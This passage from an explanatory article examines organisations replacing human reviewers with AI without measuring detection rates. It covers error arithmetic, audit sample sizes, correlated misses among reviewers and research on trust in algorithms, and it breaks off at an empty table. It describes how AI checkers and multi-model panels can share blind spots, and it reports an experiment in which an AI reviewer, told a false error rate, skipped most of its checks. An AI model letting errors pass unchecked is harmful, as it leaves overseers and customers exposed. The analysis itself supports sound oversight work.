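# Replacing human reviewers with AI without measuring what they catch

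## What human reviewers do and how AI comes to replace them

A reviewer is a person or system whose job is to find errors in work before it takes effect or soon after. Radiologists read scans for tumours, inspectors check machined parts, programmers read each other's code, and moderators decide which posts stay online. Organisations increasingly hand this work to AI. Some first measure how many errors the people and the AI each catch. Others judge the AI by how good its work looks, and they can end up catching fewer errors without knowing it.

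A hypothetical insurer sends customers 10,000 letters a month about their claims. A team of eight clerks checks every letter for wrong sums, misquoted policy terms and wrong deadlines before it goes out. The insurer then buys an AI system that reads a letter in seconds. A manager picks out fifty letters that the system has checked, is satisfied with them, and disbands the team.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 letters contain a real error, so the *prevalence* of errors is 2%. If the clerks stop 160 of those 200 letters, their *detection rate* (in medicine, sensitivity) is 80%. If they also hold back 98 of the 9,800 sound letters, their *false alarm rate* is 1%. The 40 faulty letters they miss are *escaped errors*, which reach customers. If the AI system has a detection rate of 50%, escaped errors rise from 40 to 100 a month, and nobody at the insurer knows either number.

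*Perceived parity* is the manager's belief, based on an impression, that the system checks as well as the clerks did. Fifty letters would contain only about one error even if nobody had checked them, which is too few to tell a good checker from a poor one. *Measured parity* would require the clerks and the system to judge the same large batch of letters separately, and someone to establish which letters were really wrong. The manager would then compare the detection rates and false alarm rates. The AI might do better than the clerks. At a detection rate of 90%, it would miss only 20 errors a month, and by that measure the manager's decision would have been right, though the fifty letters would still have been poor evidence for it.

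A polished appearance is an especially weak guide to the quality of AI output. In *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, an opinion piece for accountants, Farrell (2026) argues that the output looks excellent everywhere, which makes it harder to find the parts that need scrutiny. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) report a related complaint from a programmer that a colleague's good record used to justify a lighter reading, but now every change needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

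Some employers cut jobs before they have even an impression of how well AI does the work. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, surveyed executives about job cuts. The newsletter article *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39% of the 1,006 who answered had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21% had made large ones. The figures cover jobs of every kind, so they do not show how many reviewer jobs were cut.

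### Three changes that people confuse

The hypothetical insurer replaced its only check with AI. Every error the AI misses now reaches a customer, so the AI's detection rate is the detection rate of the whole process.

A more cautious insurer might have two clerks read each letter and replace only one of them with AI, as some breast-screening programmes have tried with the second radiologist. The AI's own detection rate then matters less than what the remaining clerk catches in the letters the AI gets wrong. If the clerk and the AI tend to miss the same errors (correlated misses), the pair will catch fewer errors than expected from their separate detection rates.

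Or the clerks may stay but do a different job. They may see each letter with the AI's verdict attached, read only the letters the AI flags, or spot-check one in a hundred. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, describes how, when a machine takes over the search for defects in a factory, an active inspector becomes a passive supervisor and lapses of attention become more pronounced.

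Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. Human review can be this thorough, but having a person check each story does not show how much that person catches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, defines error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour by the system and deciding whether to override it. A clerk with ten seconds per letter and no access to the claim file can do neither. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to reach their own judgment.

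One company can go through all three changes together. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completes. The volume of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and the company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The later figures imply that at least 16% of changes had an AI reviewer and no human one, and that at least half had both.

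The share of changes that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

### What a reviewer may do besides flagging listed errors

The clerks at the invented insurer may do more than compare letters with a checklist. They may:

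- notice what a letter leaves out, such as the customer's right to appeal, when every sentence in it is correct;
- ask whether the letter should exist at all, because it demands a form that the customer sent in last month;
- take something new to a manager, such as the same repair bill turning up in six unrelated claims;
- learn the trade, so that today's junior clerk can settle the difficult claims in five years' time;
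- supply the trusted answers, or *reference standard*, against which the insurer can score a new clerk or an AI system.

Some teams do none of this, and AI may do parts of it better. For example, a system with access to every claim file is well placed to spot the repeated repair bill. Each item is a separate assertion that needs its own evidence, and comparing detection rates on a list of known errors does not directly test any of them.

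Researchers have studied these other functions closely in software. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird examined reviewing at Microsoft years before language models could do it. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the 873 programmers and testers they surveyed, but only 78 of the 570 review comments they classified (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 dealt with logical slips such as a wrong condition, six with high-level problems and five with security. Another 29% of the comments proposed improvements to code that already worked. All but one of the people interviewed also described review as a way to learn, though only 12 comments showed people sharing knowledge in writing.

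That result suggests that a company which counts only defects will overlook much of what its reviewers do, and that the defect-finding it hopes to preserve may have been modest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) adds onboarding new staff and governance to the purposes of code review.

Newman and colleagues studied how these functions have changed since AI began writing much of the code. They interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company, putting each question to part of the sample. Deciding whether the work should exist has become a bigger part of the job, as 56% of those asked said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, against 15% who disagreed. But 62% said that reviewing feels less like mentoring, and 50% found it less valuable for learning new ways to code, against 28%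 who did not. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review still helps them keep up with their own codebase.

These are perceptions, and they mix the effects of AI that writes code with those of AI that reviews it. On AI review specifically, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people who receive a ready-made risk report may stop reading the code itself, and that the "implicit mentoring" in review would suffer as a result. No measurement supports this prediction, but it is plausible.

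The supply of trusted answers gets less attention than mentoring, but losing it would make every other loss harder to find. The insurer has dismissed the people who can tell a wrong letter from a right one, and it will need such people if it wants to know next year how well its AI system performs. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, see a similar danger in scientific peer review. They fear that human expertise will give way to "attrition that no one notices until trust fades completely", though they would gladly give software tedious work such as verifying references.

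### Why the loss can be quiet

A clerk who stops a faulty letter leaves a record, such as a note, a correction or a second draft. If a clerk or an AI system misses the error, the letter is logged as approved, just like a sound one. The insurer's log can therefore look better as its checking gets worse. It showed 160 justified stops a month with the clerks and shows 100 with the AI system, and a manager could easily conclude that the letters are improving. The insurer saves eight salaries immediately, but it discovers the missed errors only if customers notice them and complain, and someone then traces the complaints back to the check.

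Substitute measures do not always help. He and colleagues looked for damage by tracking the share of code changes that developers later had to undo, which declined slightly over the period. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They also point out that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, so the company could have lost nothing or could be slowly accumulating losses. Counting review activity is no more reliable, because automated comments inflate the count. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at this company.

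The savings may also be less certain than they look. Angelo (2026) reported on a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforces, and the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on investment.

### The case for replacement

Human reviewers make mistakes, and an organisation that has never measured how much they catch may be accepting a detection rate that it would not accept from a machine. See and colleagues report that most visual inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, a figure that dates back to research from 1975, and that manufacturing inspectors miss real defects much more often than they raise false alarms. They also cite studies with detection rates of around 50% for a common method of finding surface cracks, in which a dye seeps into the flaw. Reviewers also disagree about quality.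 Dougherty and Kiesler recount that two committees of the machine learning conference NeurIPS assessed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 43 of them.

Some reviewing also harms the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About a third had encountered child sexual abuse material. Almost a quarter scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress, and those who saw distressing content daily scored worse than those who saw it less often. This link with exposure suggests that the work caused the distress, though a single survey cannot prove it. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, note that moderators report anxiety,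 depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They examine altering the images that moderators view, but software that removed the worst material before anyone saw it would spare people more.

The more common arguments are cost and speed. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes both forcefully for software. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. An AI reviewer can take in the whole file, its tests and its history, and it applies the same scrutiny at any hour. Monperrus also argues against having AI write the code and people check it. Human reviewing capacity does not grow with the amount of code, so the queue lengthens and tired reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. Keeping them preserves only the appearance of assurance. Monperrus would reserve human approval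 for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

Reviewers' own accounts give this some support. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said they now review less thoroughly than they would like more often than before, while 19% said this happens less often. Among those asked about using AI for review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviewing and 4% thought it had made it worse. Organizations already differ on whether humans should review code. The software company StrongDM forbids human review in the instructions to its AI agents, while guidelines from the Debian project require it for every change.

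Monperrus reports no new experiment, and much of the evidence in the paper concerns how well AI repairs code or how useful its review comments are, not what share of defects it catches. The paper also cites security tests in which AI scanners beat many human reviewers. Monperrus concedes that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a language model may simply approve it, and that a model may overlook the weaknesses that models of its own family tend to write. As a safeguard, Monperrus proposes letting a change through only when several independent AI reviewers agree. How much that adds depends on how often the reviewers miss the same things.

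## The arithmetic of rare errors and second checks

When errors are rare, a reviewer can miss many of them and still have almost perfect overall accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 letters contain an error, a prevalence of 1%. Approving every letter unread would be 99.0% accurate. If human reviewers catch 80 of the errors, an AI system catches 60, and neither raises a false alarm, the humans are 99.8% accurate and the AI is 99.6% accurate. These figures differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but twice as many faulty letters reach customers under AI review, 40 instead of 20.

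Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, warn radiologists that two tests can have the same overall accuracy even when one catches most disease but raises many false alarms, and the other misses much of it but raises few.

### A pilot with two errors in it

Suppose a manager tries the AI system on 200 letters before buying it. If 1% of letters contain an error, the pilot will include about two errors. If it includes exactly two, the AI has a 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, chance of catching both. It would get a perfect score in more than a third of such pilots, even though it misses 40% of errors overall. The people would catch both errors only 64% of the time. If the AI and the people review the same letters and their misses are unrelated, the AI catches at least as many errors as the people in 54% of these pilots.

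A random batch of 200 letters may also contain three errors, or it may contain none, which happens 13% of the time. When the varying number of errors is taken into account, the AI lets nothing through in 45% of pilots and the people let nothing through in 67%. A pilot of 200 letters with no missed errors is therefore weak evidence for either of them.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four AI models on six kinds of financial document work, in three set-ups each, which made 72 combinations. Of these, 57 passed a demonstration, meaning one correct run on one case, but only 32 also met a stricter standard that required, among other things, 99% accuracy across every case and repeat. Inaccuracy contributed to the failure of 22 of the other 25. Ahuja set the stricter standard from a practitioner's judgment, and a looser one would have narrowed the gap.

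One of the six tasks was to check whether an account's closing balance agreed with its list of transactions. Half the cases contained a planted discrepancy. One model did about as well as chance. A guess is right half the time, so a single demonstration would often fail to expose a model that was guessing.

### How many errors a fair comparison needs

Statisticians size a comparison by fixing two risks in advance. At a significance level of 5%, a test will wrongly report a difference between two equally good reviewers 5% of the time. At a power of 80%, it will detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for two separate samples:

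n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] ÷ (d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two detection rates, n is the number of errors each reviewer must face, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the two chosen risks. For detection rates of 80% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 errors. Letters without errors do not count towards that number, so, as Monti and colleagues explain, it has to be divided by the prevalence of errors. This gives about 8,000 letters for each reviewer, 40 times the size of the pilot.

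The requirement grows quickly as errors become rarer or the reviewers more alike:

| Prevalence of errors | Detection rates compared | Errors per reviewer | Items per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% and 50% | about 36 | about 1,800 |
| 1% | 80% and 60% | about 80 | about 8,000 |
| 1% | 80% and 70% | about 290 | about 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 80% and 60% | about 80 | about 80,000 |

The top row describes the hypothetical insurer, which could have compared its clerks with its AI system using less than two weeks of letters for each.

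Comparing two reviewers takes fewer items if both judge the same ones. In an example from Monti and colleagues, an automatic method for finding fractures is right 95% of the time and a radiologist 90%. Showing the difference takes 438 patients if both judge every image, but 870 if each judges a separate set of 435. A company can also plant known errors to avoid reading thousands of letters without errors, provided that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

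These numbers are enough to detect a difference, but measuring a detection rate of 80% to within five percentage points requires about 246 errors, or 24,600 letters at 1% prevalence. A small comparison that finds no significant difference is therefore not evidence of equal performance. Naqvi and colleagues describe pilots as useful for planning a study but too small to detect effects, and they warn against using the effect seen in a pilot to choose the size of the later study.

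The formula also works only if someone knows which letters are wrong. Ahuja found a mistake in the study's answer key, which had marked two models wrong for correct answers. A third model had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.

### What a clean audit can rule out

A manager might ask an expert to read a random sample of the letters the AI has approved, instead of comparing reviewers. Even if the expert finds no errors, the share of approved letters that contain errors could still be well above zero.

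Suppose a share q of the approved letters contains an error. One letter drawn at random is error-free with probability 1 − q, and n letters are all error-free with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By convention, we rule out any q that would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining q satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. After n audits that find no errors, one can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

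Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to caution surgeons who reported operations without complications. None of the published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations that Eypasch examined included a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, these results were still compatible with rates from 0.4% to 12%.

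Even if an expert had confirmed that all fifty of the insurer's letters were sound, the rule would only put the error rate below 6%. The rate before any checking was 2%, so the sample could not rule out an AI system that stops no errors.

Clean audits are also an awkward way to show that an AI does no worse than people. In the 1% example, people let an error through in 0.2% of letters, so the AI would need 1,500 clean audits in a row (3 ÷ 0.002) to show that it matches them. People themselves would achieve such a run only about 5% of the time. The rule works best for a system whose error rate is far below the required limit.

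The 3/n bound also assumes that the auditor catches every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3.75/n. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a study of partial audits, assumes that every sampled claim is checked perfectly. Even then, the audits reveal least when a document has only a few errors among mostly correct claims. A random check of ten claims misses the error 90% of the time if one claim in 100 is false, and 99% of the time if one in 1,000 is.

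### When two reviewers miss the same errors

If every item goes to two reviewers, an error escapes only when both miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of errors that they miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the chance that two AI models both accept a false claim, and the same algebra applies to any two reviewers:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

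If two reviewers miss an error with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss it is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of their misses. The covariance depends on ρ, the correlation between the misses. When ρ is 0, the covariance is also 0, and a miss by one reviewer doesn't change the probability that the other will miss the error too.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are uncorrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 gives 4%, so four errors in every 100 get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, and twelve get past both. That is three times as many, even though each reviewer tested alone would still catch 80% of errors.

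Two reviewers' individual miss rates set only wide limits on the share of errors that both miss. That share can't exceed the better reviewer's miss rate. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, reviewers who miss 10% and 5% of errors would jointly miss 0.5% if their misses were independent, but could jointly miss as much as 5%.

Suppose an organisation replaces one of two human readers, and the remaining reader misses 20% of errors. If a replacement misses 30% and its misses are uncorrelated with the remaining reader's, the pair leaves 6% of errors uncaught. If a replacement misses only 10% but the correlation is 0.5, the pair leaves 8% uncaught. The replacement with the worse record is the better partner here, and testing each candidate alone would not show this.

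Two reviewers can miss the same errors without consulting each other. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains this by the difficulty of the errors. For example, if one fifth of errors are hard, and each reviewer misses 80% of the hard errors and 5% of the easy ones, each misses 20% overall. Even if the reviewers work independently on every error, 13% of errors get past both, because the errors the first reviewer misses are mostly hard ones.

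Littlewood and colleagues prove that applying the same checking method twice never catches more errors, on average, than it would if the two checks missed errors independently, and it catches as many only if every error is equally hard to find. Two different methods can do better than that if the errors that are hard for one are easy for the other. A person and an AI system might complement each other in this way, but this would have to be measured. The proof is also relevant to Monperrus's proposal to let code through when several AI reviewers agree, because using copies of one model comes close to repeating one method.

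*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between AI reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared misses without trusted answers. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. In their illustration, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true statement, so the method finds 6 of the 10 shared errors. In the other 4, the models consistently agree on the wrong answer, which the method can't distinguish from agreement on the right one.

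### When checking stops paying for itself

Review may take more time than preventing the errors is worth. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person's choice of whether to check drafts written by AI.

A draft contains a serious error with probability q, and the person checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each further minute adds less to that chance than the one before. Repairing an error takes R minutes. An error that the check misses takes up c minutes of someone's time later.

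When checking begins, each minute has a probability of about q/κ of finding an error, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Starting to check therefore saves time only if q is greater than κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error wastes 600, so checking takes more time than it saves if fewer than 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, of drafts contain errors.

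Above the threshold, a well-informed person stops checking when another minute of it would save less than a minute of later work. Then 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, whether the AI made errors in 2% of drafts or in 20%. Better AI therefore speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of drafts sent out with errors, until it is good enough to use without checking.

The model also shows why too much trust can look like efficiency. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error, and compare someone who knows this with someone who believes the figure is 1%:

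| Average per draft | Knows the rate is 10% | Believes it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent checking and repairing | 13 | 1 |
| Drafts sent out with an error | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Minutes lost later to escaped errors | 5 | 51 |
| Total minutes | 18 | 52 |

A manager who looks only at working time sees 12 minutes saved on every draft. But ten times as many errors escape, and the overall loss is about 34 minutes a draft, though it may fall on another department or on a customer. Someone who believes that the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes less time, only about 7 minutes. Even working time needs to be measured, since developers in a study by the research organisation METR misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points.

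Anyone who wants to stop checking must first show that the error rate is below the threshold. For a threshold of 0.85%, the exact form of the rule of three requires 352 audited drafts with no errors. Even an AI system with an error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, would pass this test only about 24% of the time.

Lijo also gives a simple way to weigh a lower detection rate against the time saved, by dividing the time saved per item by the extra escaped errors per item. A manager can't do this calculation without knowing the detection rates. In the example that opened this section, AI review lets through 0.2 percentage points more faulty letters than human review. If it saves three minutes of human work per letter, the break-even point is 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, per escaped error. The AI is the better choice if an escaped error takes less than that to put right,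 even though it catches fewer errors.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one serious error, that there are no false alarms, and that repairs always work. It also assumes that people choose the checking time that minimises total cost, including costs to others. Some results depend on these assumptions. For example, the rate of escaped errors is no longer constant if people stop at the first error they find. The result about over-trust is more robust. Regardless of how the chance of finding an error grows with time, a person who underestimates the error rate will never check for longer, or let through fewer errors, than one who knows it.

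Lijo tested that prediction on Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, which reviewed short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the briefs, such as a number from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The model could look up the true figures one at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full 27-minute check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

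In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it made lookups in all 40 briefs and let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors.

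The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, and missed errors only in briefs where it had not looked at the relevant figures. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer described the drafter's claimed 3% error rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Given the prices in its instructions, checking nothing was a reasonable response to a 3% error rate, so the failure began with the false figure.

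The experiment tested one AI model and no people, with planted errors and explicit costs, and it was large enough to detect only big effects. One result also departed from the theory, which predicts that checking will increase gradually with the stated error rate. When Lijo varied that rate truthfully, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of briefs.

The same study includes a case where dropping review would have been justified. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors. If each brief counts as an independent audit, its error rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. Sonnet checked every figure in 20 of Haiku's drafts and found nothing to correct, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

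## Experiments on how people judge AI against human judgment

Lijo's AI reviewer skipped its checks because its instructions contained a false error rate. Most people who decide whether to trust an AI system aren't given an error rate. Psychologists have studied what people go by instead, mostly in forecasting and estimation tasks rather than reviewing. Two well-known results seem to conflict, but what the participants had seen before they chose explains most of the difference. In one, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm (*algorithm appreciation*). In the other, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than they did (*algorithm aversion*).

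### Trust before any evidence

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Some were told the figure came from other people, and others were told it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true because the figure was an average of people's guesses from an earlier experiment. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds.

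The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds and then moves to 153 has covered half of the distance to 163, a weight of 50%. A weight of 0% means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it completely. Logg and colleagues repeated the experiment with other people and other tasks:

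| Task | Weight on advice said to come from people | Weight on advice said to come from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 30% | 45% |
| Guessing a person's weight (repeat) | 35% | 50% |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 21% | 37% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 26% | 38% |

The advice was identical within each task, so the label alone changed the weight people gave it by 12 to 16 percentage points. Participants had seen no record of how well either source performed. Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues described the attraction task to 119 researchers, who predicted on average that people would give human advice 14 points more weight.

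These participants did not trust algorithms blindly. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one person or from an algorithm that combined the guesses of 314 people. By the researchers' benchmark, participants should have given the one person's guess a weight of 50% and the algorithm's a weight of 100%. They gave the person's guess 24% and the algorithm's 34%, so they relied more on the algorithm but made too little use of both.

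The preference for the algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. In another experiment, where participants chose which estimate would determine their pay, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. A manager who replaces a team of clerks is choosing between an algorithm and other people's judgment, the case where the preference was stronger.

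Human reviewers might judge AI differently from the public. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source and did not share the public's clear preference for algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they gave good advice too little weight. The two groups differed in more than expertise, so the comparison does not prove that expertise caused the resistance. It does suggest that a reviewer's objections to an AI system, like a manager's enthusiasm for one, are weak evidence of its quality.

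### What people do after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to use details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. In the first round of the main design, some participants saw the model's forecasts, some made their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. The first three groups learned the true result after each of 15 forecasts. All participants then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

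The model did better than people in all five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast student success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Those who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better overall.

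Confidence ratings help explain this. In the first study, people rated their confidence in the model at about 3.1 out of 5 if they had not seen its results and about 2.6 if they had. Seeing their own results hardly changed their confidence in themselves, even though their mistakes were larger than the model's.

The control groups, which had seen no mistakes, behaved much like the participants in *Algorithm appreciation*. Logg and colleagues point out that these groups either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent before receiving any feedback. The two papers therefore describe people before and after they see an algorithm make mistakes. Seeing mistakes does not always lead to aversion, though. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing it err.

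People at first trust an algorithm without evidence, and may later distrust it even when evidence shows that it is better. Managers who try AI and human reviewers side by side could therefore learn the truth about every item and still choose the worse reviewer, if they react to memorable mistakes instead of counting them all.

### Which reaction to expect

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and six colleagues combined 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. They found that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and the task as impersonal. Detecting fraud and sorting large datasets meet both conditions, while therapy and job interviews do not. The paper, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), reports a preference for AI of 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions hold, and a preference for humans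 of 0.50 when either fails.

Much reviewing looks impersonal. Checking letters for wrong sums is closer to detecting fraud than to therapy, so people are more likely to appreciate AI than to be averse to it if they believe it is good at the task. However, the first condition concerns perceived capability. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable people would think AI was in each context. The meta-analysis therefore explains how beliefs about AI's capability affect people's preferences, but does not test whether those beliefs are true.

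It also found that the preference for AI was stronger in studies where each participant judged either AI or humans than in studies where each participant judged both. A manager trying out AI who looks only at its output is in a similar position to participants who judged only one. The preference was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, which is a reason to be cautious about satisfaction surveys.

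Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed an earlier study of attitudes to medical AI. People preferred the human provider when they read that both had performed equally well, but clearly preferred the AI when they read that it had performed better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, by contrast, people watched a better algorithm make mistakes one at a time and became less willing to use it. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but managers may judge AI better from a summary of error rates than from a series of examples.

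Direct repeats of the two original experiments, but with language models, are hard to find. The closest recent work is *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), which showed 900 people records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. The records were the same for everyone, but participants read that they came from stock-market predictions by a language model, predictions by a human forecaster or rolls of dice. They then decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. A better record raised their expectations most when they thought it was a human's, somewhat less when they thought it was the AI's and least when they thought it came from dice.

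Participants then heard that they had done well or badly at the task, and chose between an AI and a human for a final round. Negative feedback did not turn people away from AI detectably more than from humans. This is some evidence against the idea that people tolerate AI's failures less than humans' failures, but the feedback was about the participants' own decisions on when to rely on a prediction, so the experiment did not repeat the test in *Algorithm Aversion*.

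Other recent experiments still find signs of reluctance. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), one of the few that resemble real reviewing, participants looked for fractures in X-rays with advice supposedly from an algorithm or a person. They took longer to respond when they thought the advice was algorithmic. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) starts from the finding that people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than an identical human one, and proposes presenting the algorithm as the conventional way to do the job. If that works, criticism of AI's mistakes may soften as AI review becomes normal.

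### Why users may not see a reviewer's mistakes

These experiments suggest that people may be less likely to become averse to an AI reviewer, because aversion requires seeing mistakes and a reviewer's misses are hard to see, though none of them tested this. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw the true answer after each of the model's forecasts of student success, which were off by about 23 percentile points on average. In ordinary use, nobody tells a manager at the hypothetical insurer whether the approved letters contain errors. Even if someone revealed the truth about 15 letters, the manager would have only a 14% chance of seeing a miss, because the AI system misses an error in only one letter in 100.

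Users may therefore keep their initial trust for as long as failures stay rare or hidden, and lose it only when one becomes public.

False alarms are different because someone has to deal with every letter the system wrongly holds back. Users could lose patience with a system that catches most errors but raises many false alarms, yet be content with one that misses half the errors but rarely interrupts them. If so, everyday experience would lead users to prefer the wrong system wherever missed errors have serious consequences.

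The initial trust can still be justified. It was in *Algorithm Aversion*, where participants who bet on their own forecasts instead of the model's could expect a smaller bonus. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

### How researchers rated AI reviews of their papers

Scientific peer review offers a larger and more realistic test of people's impressions of AI judgment. AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the project and a survey that drew 5,834 responses from authors and programme committee members. The conference clearly labelled the AI reviews, did not let them give scores, and added them to the human reviews without replacing any human reviewers.

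Respondents rated reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria and favored AI reviews over human ones on six. The largest advantage, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors, and the advantage for thoroughness was 0.48. Respondents favored human reviews on the other three criteria, judging AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

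Committee members also answered questions about what the AI reviews had found and missed:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
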